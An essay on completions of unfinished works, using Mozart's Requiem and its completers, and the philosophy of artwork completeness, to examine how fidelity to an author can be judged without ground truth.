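# Completions of unfinished works as precedents for judging fidelity without ground truth

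## What a completion is and why its fidelity is hard to judge

A completion is a usable whole that someone makes from a work its author left unfinished. Franz Xaver Süssmayr finished Mozart's Requiem after Mozart's death, Friedrich Engels put together the third volume of *Capital* from Karl Marx's manuscripts, and Marion Mainwaring finished Edith Wharton's novel *The Buccaneers*. The completer, who supplies what the author did not, is usually one person, sometimes a team, and lately a machine.

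People who hear or read a completion tend to ask whether the completer got it right. They can check most imitations, for example by comparing a copy of a painting with the original. A completion would have to be compared with the author's own finished version, the ground truth, which does not exist. The following sections cover eight cases, from Mozart's Requiem to a language model that answers questions in the manner of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The Dennett case is the exception, because he was alive to answer the same questions. In the other seven, people had to judge by some other standard.

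Completions resemble several other kinds of work. The editor of a critical edition works out what the author wrote and adds nothing, as when a Shakespeare editor compares the 1608 and 1623 texts of *King Lear*. A performing version makes a draft playable without claiming to be the work the author would have finished. Deryck Cooke used the term for his score of Mahler's Tenth Symphony, but he still had to fill in missing notes, so a performing version differs from a more ambitious completion mostly in what its maker claims for it. A forger hides the fact that someone else made the work, as Han van Meegeren did when he sold his own paintings as Vermeers. A sequel starts from a finished work, as Alexandra Ripley's *Scarlett* does from Margaret Mitchell's *Gone with the Wind*.

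Fidelity means agreement with what the author decided or would have decided. It is separate from quality and correctness. A completer with more talent or time than the author might write an ending that is better but less faithful. Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in two different places on Watson's body. Someone finishing a Sherlock Holmes story today could fix that inconsistency, but the result would be, if anything, less like Conan Doyle. The difference between fidelity and correctness matters more in scholarship, because a faithful reconstruction of a missing proof has to include any mistake the mathematician was about to make.

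### Unrecorded decisions and unmade ones

The phrase "decided or would have decided" covers two different situations. Wilkie Collins left detailed plans for the last third of his novel *Blind Love*, and Walter Besant wrote it. A reader can compare Besant's text with those plans and see where he departed from them. Jack London wrote 20,000 words of *The Assassination Bureau, Ltd* but could not think of a logical ending, so Robert L. Fish later supplied one. Fish's ending can't be checked in the same way, because London never decided on one.

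An unrecorded decision is a choice the author had made, but whose record is missing or incomplete. For example, a composer may have written out a last page that was then lost, or explained the ending to a pupil who did not write it down. If the page turned up, or the pupil later described the ending in a memoir, either would show whether the completer guessed well. An unmade decision is a choice the author had not yet made, so no document could reveal it. A completer facing an empty stave often cannot tell whether the composer had decided what went there.

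Even a recorded decision may not have been the artist's last. Orson Welles conceived a film of *Don Quixote* in 1955 and worked on it on and off until he died in 1985, and he repeatedly changed his mind about what sort of film he wanted. Anyone completing it would have to choose among his plans.

Occasionally the author is still alive to judge the completion. Arthur C. Clarke, ill and suffering from writer's block, asked Frederik Pohl to finish *The Last Theorem*, then read the result and approved it. Such approval is about the best evidence available, but it shows only that Clarke accepted Pohl's version, not that he would have written it.

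### What it takes to finish a work

Whether someone can finish another person's work depends on what finishing is. In *The Complete Work* (2014), Trogdon and Livingston begin by rejecting the two obvious answers, one of which is that a work is finished when it meets some visible artistic standard. They imagine two identical heaps of old stones. The first is a Romanesque chapel that its builders never finished, and the second is an ornamental ruin built in a garden in the eighteenth century. Only the ornamental ruin is a complete work, so the stones' appearance can't determine whether a work is complete.

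The other obvious answer, that a work is finished when the artist judges that it is, has counterexamples. A film director might declare a film done because a dictator has threatened her, and finish it only years later. Picasso apparently said he did not know whether *Guernica* was finished, but Trogdon and Livingston think it was.

Trogdon and Livingston propose that a work is complete if and only if the artist has acquired what they call a completion disposition. Suppose a studio-mate tells a painter that the shadow beside the necklace in her portrait could be darker, and she sees that she could make a significant change. If she is disposed to leave the work alone in situations like this, she has a refrainment disposition. This is a completion disposition if it comes from her reasoning about the art, which can include her sense of what has artistic value, the genre she is working in, and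 even the deadline or the budget. Leaving the picture alone because someone will otherwise bomb the Louvre does not count, and neither does giving up on it. An artist with a completion disposition may still be ready to correct typos or add a forgotten signature.

Edward Elgar died leaving fragments of a third symphony, and the composer Anthony Payne made a whole symphony from them. Trogdon and Livingston hold that Elgar's symphony remains incomplete and that Payne completed a new, derivative work of which he is the sole author. Elgar was Payne's source rather than his collaborator, because collaborators have to share a plan and recognise that they share it, and Elgar did not think he was working with Payne.

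Bacharach and Tollefsen (2015) object in *You Complete Me* that recent accounts of completeness make posthumous works impossible. They hold that other people can complete a dead artist's unfinished work, and that crediting the dead artist is justified. Much of this dispute is about who should get credit, and a completion can be faithful even if the dead artist shouldn't be credited with it. For example, Payne's completion of Elgar's symphony could be entirely Payne's work and still agree closely with what Elgar would have written.

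Trogdon (2024), in *Complete Artworks without Authors*, describes a rival account, similar to one by Guy Rohrbaugh, on which a work is complete when it satisfies the artist's plan for it. This seems to allow someone else to complete a work by carrying out that plan. But although a print technician may come to hold exactly the same plan as the artist, only the artist's holding it bears on completeness, because the artist is the author. Besant had Collins's plan to satisfy, while Fish had to work from a plan of his own.

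Trogdon also separates genetic completeness, which concerns whether the process of making the work has reached an appropriate endpoint, from aesthetic completeness, which concerns qualities such as unity. Audiences confuse the two. The two finished movements of Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony can seem quite complete, but Trogdon and Livingston point out that this does not show that Schubert was done with the work. Audiences can make the same mistake when a completer gives a work a rounded ending.

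The philosopher K. E. Gover disagrees with the dispositional account. In *Artwork Completion*, Trogdon and Livingston (2015) reconstruct and answer six of her objections, two of which matter for completers. The first is that artists can lose a completion disposition. Théodore Géricault sent *The Raft of the Medusa* off for exhibition, then looked at it again and significantly changed the composition. If he had the disposition and then lost it, the painting would seem to have gone from complete to incomplete. Trogdon and Livingston reply that a complete work stays complete, and that they see no clear case of one becoming incomplete. They read Géricault's repainting as a sign that he had never really had the disposition.

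Gover also argues that we can only infer an artist's dispositions from behaviour, whereas we seem to know that many works are complete without inferring anything. Trogdon and Livingston accept that we infer completeness from manuscripts, published texts, letters, diaries and interviews, and that we often don't know as much as we would like. Completers have to work from the same sort of material, but they have less of it.

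According to Fileva's review of Gover's book *Art and Authority* (2018), Gover holds that works are only ever provisionally finished. A work is complete only relative to the artist's belief that it is and disposition to treat it that way, and those can change. Gover also splits authorship into two moments, making the work and then endorsing it. Kafka and Virgil left instructions to destroy their manuscripts, and other people ignored them. Fileva concludes that after an artist's death the community may do the endorsing. The public could then adopt a dead author's draft as the author's own work. But Fileva thinks generating a work counts for more than approving it, so by that reasoning the public could not do the same with additions that someone else generated to complete the work.

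The parties may be wrong to assume that there is only one kind of completion. Grafton-Cardwell, in *How to Understand the Completion of Art* (2020), argues that there are several, and that existing theories would be poor accounts of it even if there were just one. A score can be complete enough to perform but far from what the composer would have approved.

### Is there a fact about what the author would have done?

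In *Cliffhangers and Sequels*, Alward (2017) argues, with qualifications, that claims about what happens next in an unfinished story can be true or false. Alward considers stories that stop with a central character in danger and never get a sequel, as often happens when a network cancels a television series. A sequel by the original author would have settled uniquely what happened next. From this Alward concludes that, when no sequel exists, the author's narrative intentions make such claims true or false.

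Alward's argument is weakest in its step from sequels to intentions. Authors change their minds while writing. A sequel could contradict what its author had planned a year earlier, and readers would accept the sequel, which suggests that the authority comes from writing and publishing it rather than from the plan. Even if the step holds, the argument applies only where the author had intentions. Besant could be right or wrong about how *Blind Love* continues, since Collins had intentions about it. But London had looked for an ending and failed to find one, so by Alward's argument Fish's ending can be neither right nor wrong.

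An author's dispositions might be a deeper basis for judging a completion than the author's intentions. They can probably support claims about routine choices, but they look much weaker as support for the choices a completer most needs, such as how the piece ends. A fragile vase would break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, a composer who always doubled the cellos with the basses in loud passages would very probably have done it again. But Trogdon and Livingston, following the philosopher C. B. Martin, note that every claim about a disposition carries the condition "other things being equal". A fragile vase in packing material may survive the blow, and another two years of work on a symphony, with new music to hear and new reasons to be dissatisfied, could change what the composer would write.

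Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, gives a reason to stop looking for the hidden fact. On her view, "if he had lived, he would have done this" expresses an often uncertain judgement about the second half on the supposition of the first, not a factual claim. It is reasonable to be fifty per cent confident that an untossed coin would have landed heads, and this does not require a fact about how it would have landed. Similarly, a completer who accepts Edgington's view can be eighty per cent confident that Elgar would have brought a theme back, and can have good or bad grounds for that number, but has to drop the idea of an invisible original that the perfect completion would match. The decision theory forum post *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a blunter position, "counterfactual nonrealism", on which there is no fact at all about what would have happened had someone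 acted differently.

### Settling for the best hypothesis

Hypothetical intentionalism is a theory of what existing works mean that doesn't require access to the author's actual intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* defines it as the view that a work means whatever a suitably informed audience would most reasonably take the author to have intended, given what was publicly known about the author and the work when it was made. The audience's best hypothesis determines the meaning even if the author privately meant something else.

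The philosopher Noël Carroll finds this theory odd because it keeps the best hypothesis about what an author meant even if the author's private diary proves it false. Jerrold Levinson, who defends the theory, answers that the hypothesis still determines what the work means, even if the author meant something else.

Applying the theory to text that does not exist is a stretch. It would imply that the completer should aim at the ending a well-informed audience would attribute to the author, and that a newly found page in the author's hand would not make the completion wrong. That is hard to accept. A bigger problem is that Levinson limits the evidence to what the artist appears to have wanted the audience to know about the work's creation. Most composers presumably do not want audiences going through their sketches. A completer who followed the rule strictly would have to set aside the drafts,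 and without them there is usually nothing to complete.

When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, hypothetical intentionalists choose the one that makes the work artistically better. Stephen Davies objects that interpreters will then always credit the artist with the best version the work can sustain. Defenders reply that an artist need not have intended the best available reading. Such ties may be a side issue for interpreters, but they are the normal situation for completers, since most gaps allow several continuations that the evidence can't separate. A completer who always picks the best continuation is choosing for quality rather than fidelity.

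Song (2025), in *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism*, defends the theory against the charge that it arbitrarily excludes evidence such as authors' statements of their intentions. But Song also finds that the theory has difficulties with truth in fiction (what is true inside a story), which is where someone completing a novel would want to use it.

Trogdon tried to model an account of completeness on a theory of meaning and concluded that it fails. Convention and context can give a work some meaning without an author, and the author's intention, where there is one, helps determine which meaning it has. Completeness doesn't involve alternatives like this, so if convention and context are enough to make an authorless work complete, they are enough for a work with an author too, and the author's intention plays no role. An audience's agreement that a symphony sounds finished therefore can't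 make it Elgar's finished symphony, unless Elgar's intentions never mattered. Fidelity does involve alternatives, because a work could end in different ways, and a best hypothesis about the author is more useful there.

### The same gap in an emulated researcher

An emulated researcher is an AI system built to reason and answer as a particular researcher would. Anyone can look up the views a researcher published, so people want the system mainly for questions the researcher never answered, such as those about a result that came out after their death or an approach they never tried. The researcher had mostly not decided these questions, so the system is in Fish's position far more often than in Besant's. Later work may show whether its answer was correct, but not whether the researcher would have given it. A living researcher can answer the new question, but only by doing the work the system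 was supposed to save.

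## Mozart's Requiem

Süssmayr's position in completing Mozart's Requiem was partly like Besant's and partly like Fish's. For most of the work, he had Mozart's vocal lines and bass. For the rest, he may have had a reported conversation and possibly some scraps of paper, now lost, or he may have had nothing. People have argued for two centuries about what he had.

### What Mozart left

In his Vienna years Mozart usually wrote the outer parts of a whole movement first and came back later for the inner parts and the orchestra. Simon Andrews, an editor who has completed the Requiem himself, describes this method in *Mozart's working methods* (2022). Mozart could do the second stage very fast. In October 1791 he told his wife Constanze that he had orchestrated almost all of the last movement of his Clarinet Concerto over black coffee and a pipe. When he died on 5 December 1791, most of the Requiem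 was still at the first stage.

The opening movement, the Introit, is usually considered complete in Mozart's hand, though Andrews thinks Mozart left most of its instrumental staves blank. In the Kyrie, the choral parts and bass are in Mozart's hand, and the other instrumental parts are in someone else's. The next part, the Sequence, is a long medieval poem about the Last Judgement, which Mozart split into six movements. For the first five (Dies irae, Tuba mirum, Rex tremendae, Recordare and Confutatis) he wrote all the voices, the bass line and occasional cues for the orchestra. He left the two movements of the Offertory, Domine Jesu and Hostias, in the same state.

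The last movement of the Sequence, the Lacrimosa, breaks off after eight bars, two for violins and violas and then six for the chorus over a bass. No page in Mozart's hand survives for the Sanctus, Benedictus or Agnus Dei. Süssmayr fitted the words of the closing Communion to music from the Introit and the Kyrie.

Mozart probably chose to stop at the eighth bar of the Lacrimosa and go on to the Offertory, though according to legend he died at that point. In *Lacrymosa* (2025) Andrews points to a blank page between the end of the Confutatis and the start of the Lacrimosa. Mozart would presumably have used that page if he had been writing straight through, so the eight bars were probably already on another sheet. Andrews also doubts that a melodist like Mozart was stuck for the next phrase. He thinks the difficulty was how to end the Sequence, the longest stretch of continuous music in the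 work, without overshadowing what came after it. If so, Mozart had not decided how to end the Lacrimosa, at least when he put the page aside, and Süssmayr could not have found the right ending in a better source.

### Eybler, Süssmayr and the forged signature

Count Franz von Walsegg had commissioned the Requiem anonymously in memory of his wife and meant to present it as his own composition. He had paid half the fee in advance. Constanze needed the other half, and to collect it she had to deliver a complete score that looked like Mozart's.

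Mozart's widow, Constanze, first signed a contract with Joseph Eybler on 21 December 1791. Eybler was a young composer whom Mozart admired and who had helped nurse him in his last illness. He wrote his orchestration into Mozart's manuscript. When he reached the point where the Lacrimosa breaks off, he added two bars of soprano melody, with no other parts, and gave the manuscript back. Andrews, in *Context and History*, notes that Eybler stopped just where someone had to compose new music.

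The job then went to Süssmayr, who was 25 and had worked as Mozart's copyist and assistant on *The Magic Flute* and *La clemenza di Tito*. According to the preface to Bärenreiter's score, he made a new score of the Sequence and the Offertory because Mozart's manuscript already contained Eybler's writing, which looked nothing like Mozart's. He imitated Mozart's handwriting and signed the new score as Mozart. Repertoire Explorer's *Einleitung*, the introduction to a recent edition, gives the wording as "di me W. A. Mozart mpria 792", meaning "by me, in my own hand, 1792", although Mozart had died in December 1791. Walsegg apparently accepted the score anyway, copied it out under his own name and conducted it in December 1793.

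Süssmayr described his share of the work in a letter of 8 February 1800 to Breitkopf & Härtel, the Leipzig firm that published the first edition that year without naming him. He claimed that the Sanctus, Benedictus and Agnus Dei were "ganz neu von mir verfertigt" (made entirely new by me). He also called his work unworthy of Mozart's great name.

The year before, Constanze had told the same firm that Mozart, seeing death approach, asked Süssmayr "to repeat the fugue at the end—as is usual in any case". In his letter, Süssmayr presented the repeat of the Kyrie fugue as his own choice, made to give the work more unity. Neither witness was neutral, since Süssmayr gained credit from every bar he claimed and Constanze had been selling copies of the work as her husband's.

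Andrews makes a fair attempt to separate the plausible part of Constanze's story from the rest. There had been very few orchestral requiems in Vienna for years, so it is odd that a singer would know what was "usual" in them. But Michael Haydn's Requiem in C minor does bring back its opening material, and Mozart had taken part in a performance of it in 1772. Constanze could most easily have learned of this practice from Mozart when he talked about his own piece.

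The deathbed scene is harder to believe. Mozart broke off the Requiem to write a Masonic cantata, which he finished on 15 November and conducted on the 18th, two days before he took to his bed. After that his hands were swollen and his doctor was bleeding him. Eybler, who was there, never mentioned any instructions. Andrews concludes that Mozart probably did plan to repeat the fugue, and that Constanze embellished how he passed the plan on. The repeat would then be an unrecorded decision that survived in one person's memory. All the evidence for it comes from Constanze, but it is still much better supported than anything in the Sanctus.

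### Weber, Stadler and the manuscripts

Süssmayr died in 1803, before the main dispute. In 1825 the music theorist Gottfried Weber published an essay questioning how much of the Requiem was really Mozart's, followed by three more articles. Maximilian Stadler, an old friend of the Mozart family who knew the manuscripts, answered with a defence in 1826 and two supplements in 1827. Stadler said that Mozart had left undone only work that most composers leave to an assistant. Andrews finds this extraordinary from someone who had seen how much was missing, and suspects Stadler of helping Constanze. Stadler's description is roughly fair for the orchestration of the Dies irae, but it can't be right about the Sanctus unless Süssmayr had Mozart's sketches for it.

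Constanze argued differently in an 1827 letter to Stadler, which Andrews discusses in *Agnus Dei* (2022). She asked him to suppose that Süssmayr had found some fragments by Mozart for the Sanctus and the rest, and wrote that the Requiem would still be Mozart's work. It is frustrating that she only supposed this, because she was one of the few people who might have known whether such fragments existed.

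More progress came from the manuscripts. In 1827 the publisher Johann Anton André issued an edition that he had corrected against manuscripts by Mozart and Süssmayr. In 1829 he printed the movements from the Dies irae to the Hostias as Mozart had written them, so that musicians could see the draft without the orchestration. *Mozart's Requiem* (1989), a reassessment of the evidence, also traces in its references how the court library in Vienna collected the originals. The library bought the complete score, which has 64 leaves, in 1838. It had also bought 22 leaves of Mozart's draft from Stadler, and Eybler had given it another 13. Scholars could then compare the complete score with the draft and see where Süssmayr had copied Mozart's notes, where he had added to them, and where he had nothing to copy.

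Editors then began to show in print who had written down each passage. Andrews's *Introduction* (2022) describes how Johannes Brahms labelled passages "M" and "S" in his 1877 edition, relying on identifications that Stadler had pencilled into the manuscript. In 1965, as part of the collected edition of Mozart's works, Leopold Nowak published one volume with Mozart's fragment alone and another with the additions by Eybler and Süssmayr, so that readers could see who had written down which notes.

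Handwriting evidence establishes who wrote the vocal parts of the Recordare and the first eight bars of the Lacrimosa, so nobody now has to argue this from style. It also shows that Mozart's signature on the score was forged and that Eybler had scored much of the Sequence before Süssmayr did.

Identifying the writer was sometimes harder. In a 1973 article, Nowak attributed the instrumental parts of the Kyrie to Franz Jacob Freystädtler, another pupil of Mozart's. In *Requiem aeternam* (2022), Andrews reports a persuasive case by Michael Lorenz that the handwriting belongs to someone else, not yet identified.

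Identifying handwriting, even with certainty, shows only who wrote out the score. Stadler's copy of the Offertory has almost the same orchestration as Süssmayr's, and scholars disagree about who copied whom even though both men's handwriting has been identified. Andrews gives three opinions in *Domine Jesu* (2022). The Mozart scholar Christoph Wolff thinks Süssmayr filled out Stadler's version. Richard Maunder, who made one of the modern completions, calls that implausible because the two scores place a "forte" on different beats. David Black suggests that Stadler may have made his copy too late to influence Süssmayr.

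Handwriting also can't show who composed the movements that matter most. The Sanctus survives in Süssmayr's handwriting, as one would expect whether he composed it himself or developed it from a scrap of Mozart's that he then threw away.

### The technical case against Süssmayr

Without handwriting as evidence, critics turned to the quality of the music. Much of their complaint is about part-writing, the way the separate voices move in relation to one another. When two voices move together an octave or a fifth apart, listeners tend to hear them as one, so musicians of Mozart's training avoided it. They were also wary of the milder "hidden" octave or fifth, in which two voices arrive at that interval by moving in the same direction. They had rules for dissonant notes too, including that a seventh should resolve by stepping down.

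Süssmayr breaks these rules quite often. In the Benedictus, the violas and first violins move in parallel octaves within a few beats of the alto's first entry. In the first Osanna, the short fugue that ends the Sanctus, he lets sevenths rise when they should fall. Andrews generally defends Süssmayr, but in *Sanctus—Osanna* he calls one cluster of mistakes there virtually impossible in Mozart.

Critics complain even more about how short the Osanna is. In a fugue, one voice sings a short tune, the subject, and the others enter with it in turn. The composer then normally develops the subject by taking it through other keys or overlapping its entries. Süssmayr brings in his four voices, adds two more entries without developing the subject, and closes with a five-bar ending. Some of the later lines repeat earlier ones note for note. Andrews suspects that Süssmayr stopped when he ran out of material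 to copy.

The Osanna returns after the Benedictus in the wrong key, B flat major instead of the original D major. Among the mature Mozart masses that Andrews looked at, only K. 262 has its second Osanna in a different key, and in that mass only the first Osanna is a fugue. The key change also forced Süssmayr to redistribute the parts among the voices, which fixed some of his mistakes and introduced new ones, including a parallel fifth between sopranos and altos.

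This is a strong case that Mozart did not write out the Osanna as it stands. But part-writing is a less reliable test of authorship bar by bar than it looks. Maunder rejected Süssmayr's continuation of the Lacrimosa for "breaches of Mozart's grammatical rules", including two hidden octaves. Andrews agrees that the octaves are there, but shows that Mozart's own bars 4 to 6 would fail the same test. He also counts eight hidden fifths or octaves in the choral parts of the Introit.

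Maunder also disliked that Süssmayr begins bar 9 on the same chord that ended bar 8. Mozart does this in his motet *Ave verum corpus*. Eybler's two abandoned bars imply the same chord, but Süssmayr may have seen them, so the agreement between the two men does not count as independent evidence. Maunder held Süssmayr to a cleaner style than Mozart's own in the Introit. This is a typicality bias, a preference for an author's most regular manner over what the author did.

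### Good ideas, badly carried out

Several scholars have instead concluded from the mistakes that the good ideas in Süssmayr's work came from Mozart's lost sketches and the execution was Süssmayr's own. Wolff, for example, describes the work as a strange mixture of amazingly good ideas and less successful execution.

Andrews thinks Süssmayr's choices in the Osanna make sense only if he knew or believed that Mozart wanted them. Süssmayr wrote a fugue even though he was short of time and weak at counterpoint, and anyone would compare it with the magnificent fugue in the Kyrie. Plain chords would have been acceptable. He then set the second Osanna to the same tune but in another key, which made more work for him.

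The Benedictus has a more concrete link to Mozart, since its melody starts much like one in an exercise book that his pupil Barbara Ployer used in 1784. In *Benedictus—Osanna*, Andrews argues that Süssmayr didn't get the melody from there, because the book was presumably Ployer's own, its tune is in another key, and only the first few bars match. Andrews also finds similar phrases in a horn concerto and a piano concerto, and warns against reading too much into such likenesses. He nevertheless favours a lost Mozart sketch as the source, because the opening harmony is so much subtler than what surrounds it. Robert Levin, another modern completer, likewise admires how the alto's entry eases the listener out of D major.

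Süssmayr had access to Mozart's papers and used them. Forty-five bars of a Mozart piano rondo turned up in 1980 among Süssmayr's works in the British Library. He also seems to have made a full version of a horn rondo that Mozart had left in draft, and Wolff thinks he assembled the Sanctus and Agnus Dei in much the same way, from leftover material. But the horn rondo differs so much from Mozart's draft that Andrews thinks Süssmayr either did not know of the draft or had no access to it. If so, the rondo is a weak precedent for faithful use of sketches.

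The argument from good ideas is also close to circular. Anyone who starts by crediting Mozart with the best passages and Süssmayr with the blunders will conclude that Süssmayr spoiled Mozart's ideas. To test the claim, one would need to know how often Süssmayr had ideas this good in pieces Mozart had no part in. The opening melody of the Sanctus, for example, is the Dies irae theme turned into the major, and it fits two readings equally well. Maunder, following Karl Marguerre, takes it as Süssmayr's attempt to tie his movement to the rest, while Andrews takes it as a point in the movement's favour.

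The Agnus Dei is a partial exception, because even Maunder, the harshest critic, accepts that Süssmayr had a sketch by Mozart for it. Agreement between a sceptic and a defender is somewhat reassuring, but nobody has the sketch.

Statistical analysis seems well suited to testing who wrote the disputed movements, and Jeremy Summerly of the Royal Academy of Music once hoped to see how a program that sorts scores by composer would classify the second half of the Requiem. No quantitative authorship study of these movements has come to light. In *Style-Based Composer Identification and Attribution of Symbolic Music Scores*, Simonetta (2025) reviewed 58 studies that try to identify composers from notated music. The disputed cases he singles out involve Bach, Josquin des Prez and the songs of Lennon and McCartney.

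Simonetta also finds that many of the studies validated their methods poorly, and that a program can score well by detecting a period or genre rather than a composer. Mozart and Süssmayr worked in the same city in the same year, and Süssmayr was imitating Mozart. Simonetta notes that in all the music studies, the programs choose from a fixed list of candidates. A Benedictus with a tune by Mozart and harmony by Süssmayr would not fit either label.

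### The "Amen" sketch

In 1960 Wolfgang Plath came across a leaf of Mozart's sketches in the state library in Berlin. It has four entries. One is an idea for the overture to *The Magic Flute*. Another is in F major, possibly for piano, but nobody has firmly identified it. At the bottom is a passage for the Rex tremendae, and just above it is the beginning of a fugue in D minor, about sixteen bars long, on the word "Amen".

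Süssmayr had ended the Lacrimosa with a two-chord "Amen", the kind congregations sing after a hymn. The leaf raised the possibility that Mozart had wanted a full fugue there. Maunder wrote that there could be no doubt he had, and Wolff was nearly as definite.

The case for putting the fugue after the Lacrimosa is good. Mozart sketched it on the same type of paper as the Requiem, which he otherwise used for late parts of *The Magic Flute* and for the Masonic cantata. This suggests that the sketch dates from the second half of 1791. Both the sketch and the Requiem are in D minor, and the fugue's subject resembles the main theme of the Introit. The word "Amen" occurs only once in the texts Mozart was setting, at the end of the Lacrimosa, where his manuscript has a gap. Finally, a fugue there would let the Sequence end as the work's other large sections do, which is one reason Levin gives for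 including it.

Andrews replies that the sketch might show only what Mozart considered. He points out that the "Amen" is above the Rex tremendae sketch on the leaf, so Mozart probably wrote it first, although the Rex tremendae comes earlier in the work. This argument is weak, as Andrews partly concedes, because he believes Mozart worked on several movements at once. Andrews also says that the subject resembles Mozart's *Misericordias Domini*, performed in Prague that September, at least as closely as it resembles the Introit. This weakens the argument from thematic likeness, but that piece was sixteen years old and its text has no "Amen", so the sketch is unlikely to have been meant for it.

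Andrews's other objections are better. Mozart rewrote the soprano line of the fugue, left it empty for four bars and then scrawled something illegible. Wherever a sketch on the leaf has a known finished version, Mozart changed the idea before using it. If he had settled on a fugue, he could have composed the Lacrimosa up to the fugue and worked out the fugue later, but he stopped after eight bars. Andrews adds that the movements of the Sequence after the Dies irae alternate between a modern style and an old-fashioned one, so a fugue would be out of place in the Lacrimosa, which should be modern under this pattern. This objection should probably count for less, because Andrews worked out the pattern from the finished movements.

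Andrews suggests that Süssmayr's two chords may be exactly right, because Michael Haydn's Requiem ends its Lacrimosa with the same cadence, but he admits in a note that Haydn puts a fairly long "Amen" chorus before the cadence.

Mozart probably considered ending the Sequence with this fugue. No one knows whether he still meant to in November, and he may not have decided. The sketch is better evidence about the ending than anything Süssmayr is known to have had, but it does not show that Süssmayr's ending was wrong.

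The "Amen" sketch is also a useful test of critics' judgment, because it is in Mozart's hand. Thomas Bauman's 1991 article "Requiem but no Piece", which objected to modern completions, called the sketch "unworthy of Mozart" and described its voices as sliding "in a huddled clump from one plodding dotted half note to the next". Levin praised the same bars for their intricate counterpoint. Bauman's remark can't count against Mozart's authorship, but it may still be a good reason not to build a new ending on a page that Mozart had perhaps given up. The disagreement also suggests caution about any critic, including Bauman's opponents, who calls a passage in Süssmayr's completion unworthy of Mozart and concludes that Mozart didn't write it.

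### What modern completers do

From the 1970s on, editors started to change the Requiem as well as label it. They have followed very different rules.

Franz Beyer's 1971 edition keeps Süssmayr's movements and mainly rewrites their orchestration. Beyer called it an "instrumentation", about as modest a title as Cooke's "performing version" for Mahler's Tenth Symphony. But he also printed an optional second ending for the Osanna, with six new bars. Andrews thinks those bars made it respectable for editors to add their own music, and that later completers did so freely.

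Maunder's rule in 1988 was to remove what Mozart had not written. He cut the Sanctus, both Osannas and the Benedictus, but kept the Agnus Dei because he believed it was based on a sketch. Applied strictly, the rule would have ended the Lacrimosa at bar 8, but Maunder replaced Süssmayr's continuation with his own and finished the "Amen" fugue himself. Andrews objects that cutting a movement is as much a modern intrusion as adding one, especially when every other requiem Mozart knew had a Sanctus.

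H. C. Robbins Landon preferred the work of Mozart's contemporaries to that of modern editors, so his 1992 version uses Eybler's orchestration as far as it goes and Süssmayr's work for the rest. Levin's version, from the 1990s, stays close to the proportions of Süssmayr's but corrects its faults. It also gives the Osanna nineteen bars of development and adds the "Amen" fugue.

Andrews keeps everything Süssmayr composed and repairs it. He changes some voices in the Lacrimosa, extends the Osanna, and omits a linking passage in the Benedictus that he considers filler. He does not use the "Amen". For a 1985 performance he had also inserted two bars after the Benedictus so that the second Osanna could return in D major, a repair Marius Flothuis had made in 1941.

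Two more versions have appeared since 2020. Bärenreiter published Michael Ostrzyga's completion in 2022 and says he based it on close comparison with Mozart's late style and church music. Ostrzyga worked in elements from other church pieces that Mozart had left as fragments, and drew on the Handel and Bach works that had influenced Mozart. According to the title page of Howard Arman's 2024 version, Arman completed numbers 1 to 10, the movements Mozart had at least begun, and kept Süssmayr's versions of numbers 11 to 14.

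| Completer | Lacrimosa after bar 8 | Sanctus and Osanna | Benedictus | Agnus Dei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer | keeps, rescored | keeps, rescored; optional longer ending | keeps, rescored | keeps, rescored |
| Maunder | replaces; adds "Amen" fugue | removes | removes | keeps |
| Landon | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Levin | corrects; adds "Amen" fugue | corrects and extends | corrects | corrects |
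| Andrews | corrects | corrects and extends | corrects, with a cut | corrects |
| Arman | completes it himself | keeps | keeps | keeps |

Some completers have gone much further. Marguerre added flutes, oboes and clarinets because he thought Mozart would have enlarged the orchestra as he went on. Mozart did use bigger orchestras elsewhere, which gives the idea some support. But as Repertoire Explorer notes, he would surely have left some trace of such a plan, such as spare staves in the score, and there is none. Marguerre's scoring may therefore be wrong for this piece even if it is typical of Mozart.

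Michael Finnissy, who made a completion in 2011, said he imagined Mozart in the present day, looking back over everything that had happened in music since 1791. Andrews admires the craftsmanship but doubts that the result is still an edition. Everyone who completes the Requiem has to choose which Mozart to imagine, and Finnissy at least stated his choice, which the others leave unstated. Mozart might have written a different Lacrimosa if he had put the work away for three years, as he did with some concertos, than if he had recovered in December 1791 and delivered the score late.

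### Knowing Mozart and studying him

Süssmayr's defenders argue that he knew Mozart and shared his musical culture, which no modern scholar can do. *Mozart*, a review of a recording by the conductor John Butt, reports that Butt stresses both points. Butt recorded an edition in which Black tries to restore Süssmayr's text to its earliest form.

The fullest scholarly defence of Süssmayr's completion is Simon Keefe's "Die Ochsen am Berge", published in the *Journal of the American Musicological Society* in 2008, which concentrates on the orchestration. Keefe reads Süssmayr's letter of 1800 as a request to have his contribution taken seriously, and points out that early nineteenth-century listeners generally admired the whole work. Writers of the time treated orchestration as a matter of real artistic decisions. Keefe therefore argues for hearing Süssmayr's scoring as a set of deliberate choices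 rather than a failed attempt at what a modern specialist would do. The journal then printed replies under the title "Finishing Mozart's Requiem".

Keefe makes a strong case that Süssmayr's scoring is a serious piece of work from 1792, but a weaker case for its fidelity. Contemporary admiration shows that the completion sounded acceptable to people who knew the style, but most of them could not have said which bars were Mozart's. In a later book, which Andrews quotes in *Coda*, Keefe argues that the Requiem people perform "can never be about Mozart alone". That is true, but it concerns what the work has become rather than what Mozart would have written.

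Closeness to Mozart could give a completer information, such as a conversation or a sketch, and a feel for the style. There is little evidence that Süssmayr received such information. The idea of repeating the fugue at the end may have come from Mozart through Constanze, and there may have been sketches, but nobody reports any instruction about the Lacrimosa. It seems unlikely that Süssmayr knew of the "Amen" sketch, which survived, while any others he might have used are lost.

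Süssmayr's feel for the style was also weaker than it might seem. Mozart had prepared for the Requiem by studying older church music and had taken themes from Handel. Andrews finds no evidence that Eybler or Süssmayr had prepared in this way or recognised the borrowings. They had also heard very little new church music with orchestra, because Joseph II had restricted it in 1783. A modern editor can consult the relevant music by Handel and Michael Haydn, the "Amen" sketch and all of Mozart's works, and can take years over the job, whereas Süssmayr had a few months at most.

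But modern editors have not converged either, despite having all that material and time. They disagree about whether the Requiem should have a Sanctus. Their scholarship has made them better at catching mistakes that Mozart would have been unlikely to make, but it has helped much less in deciding what he would have done instead.

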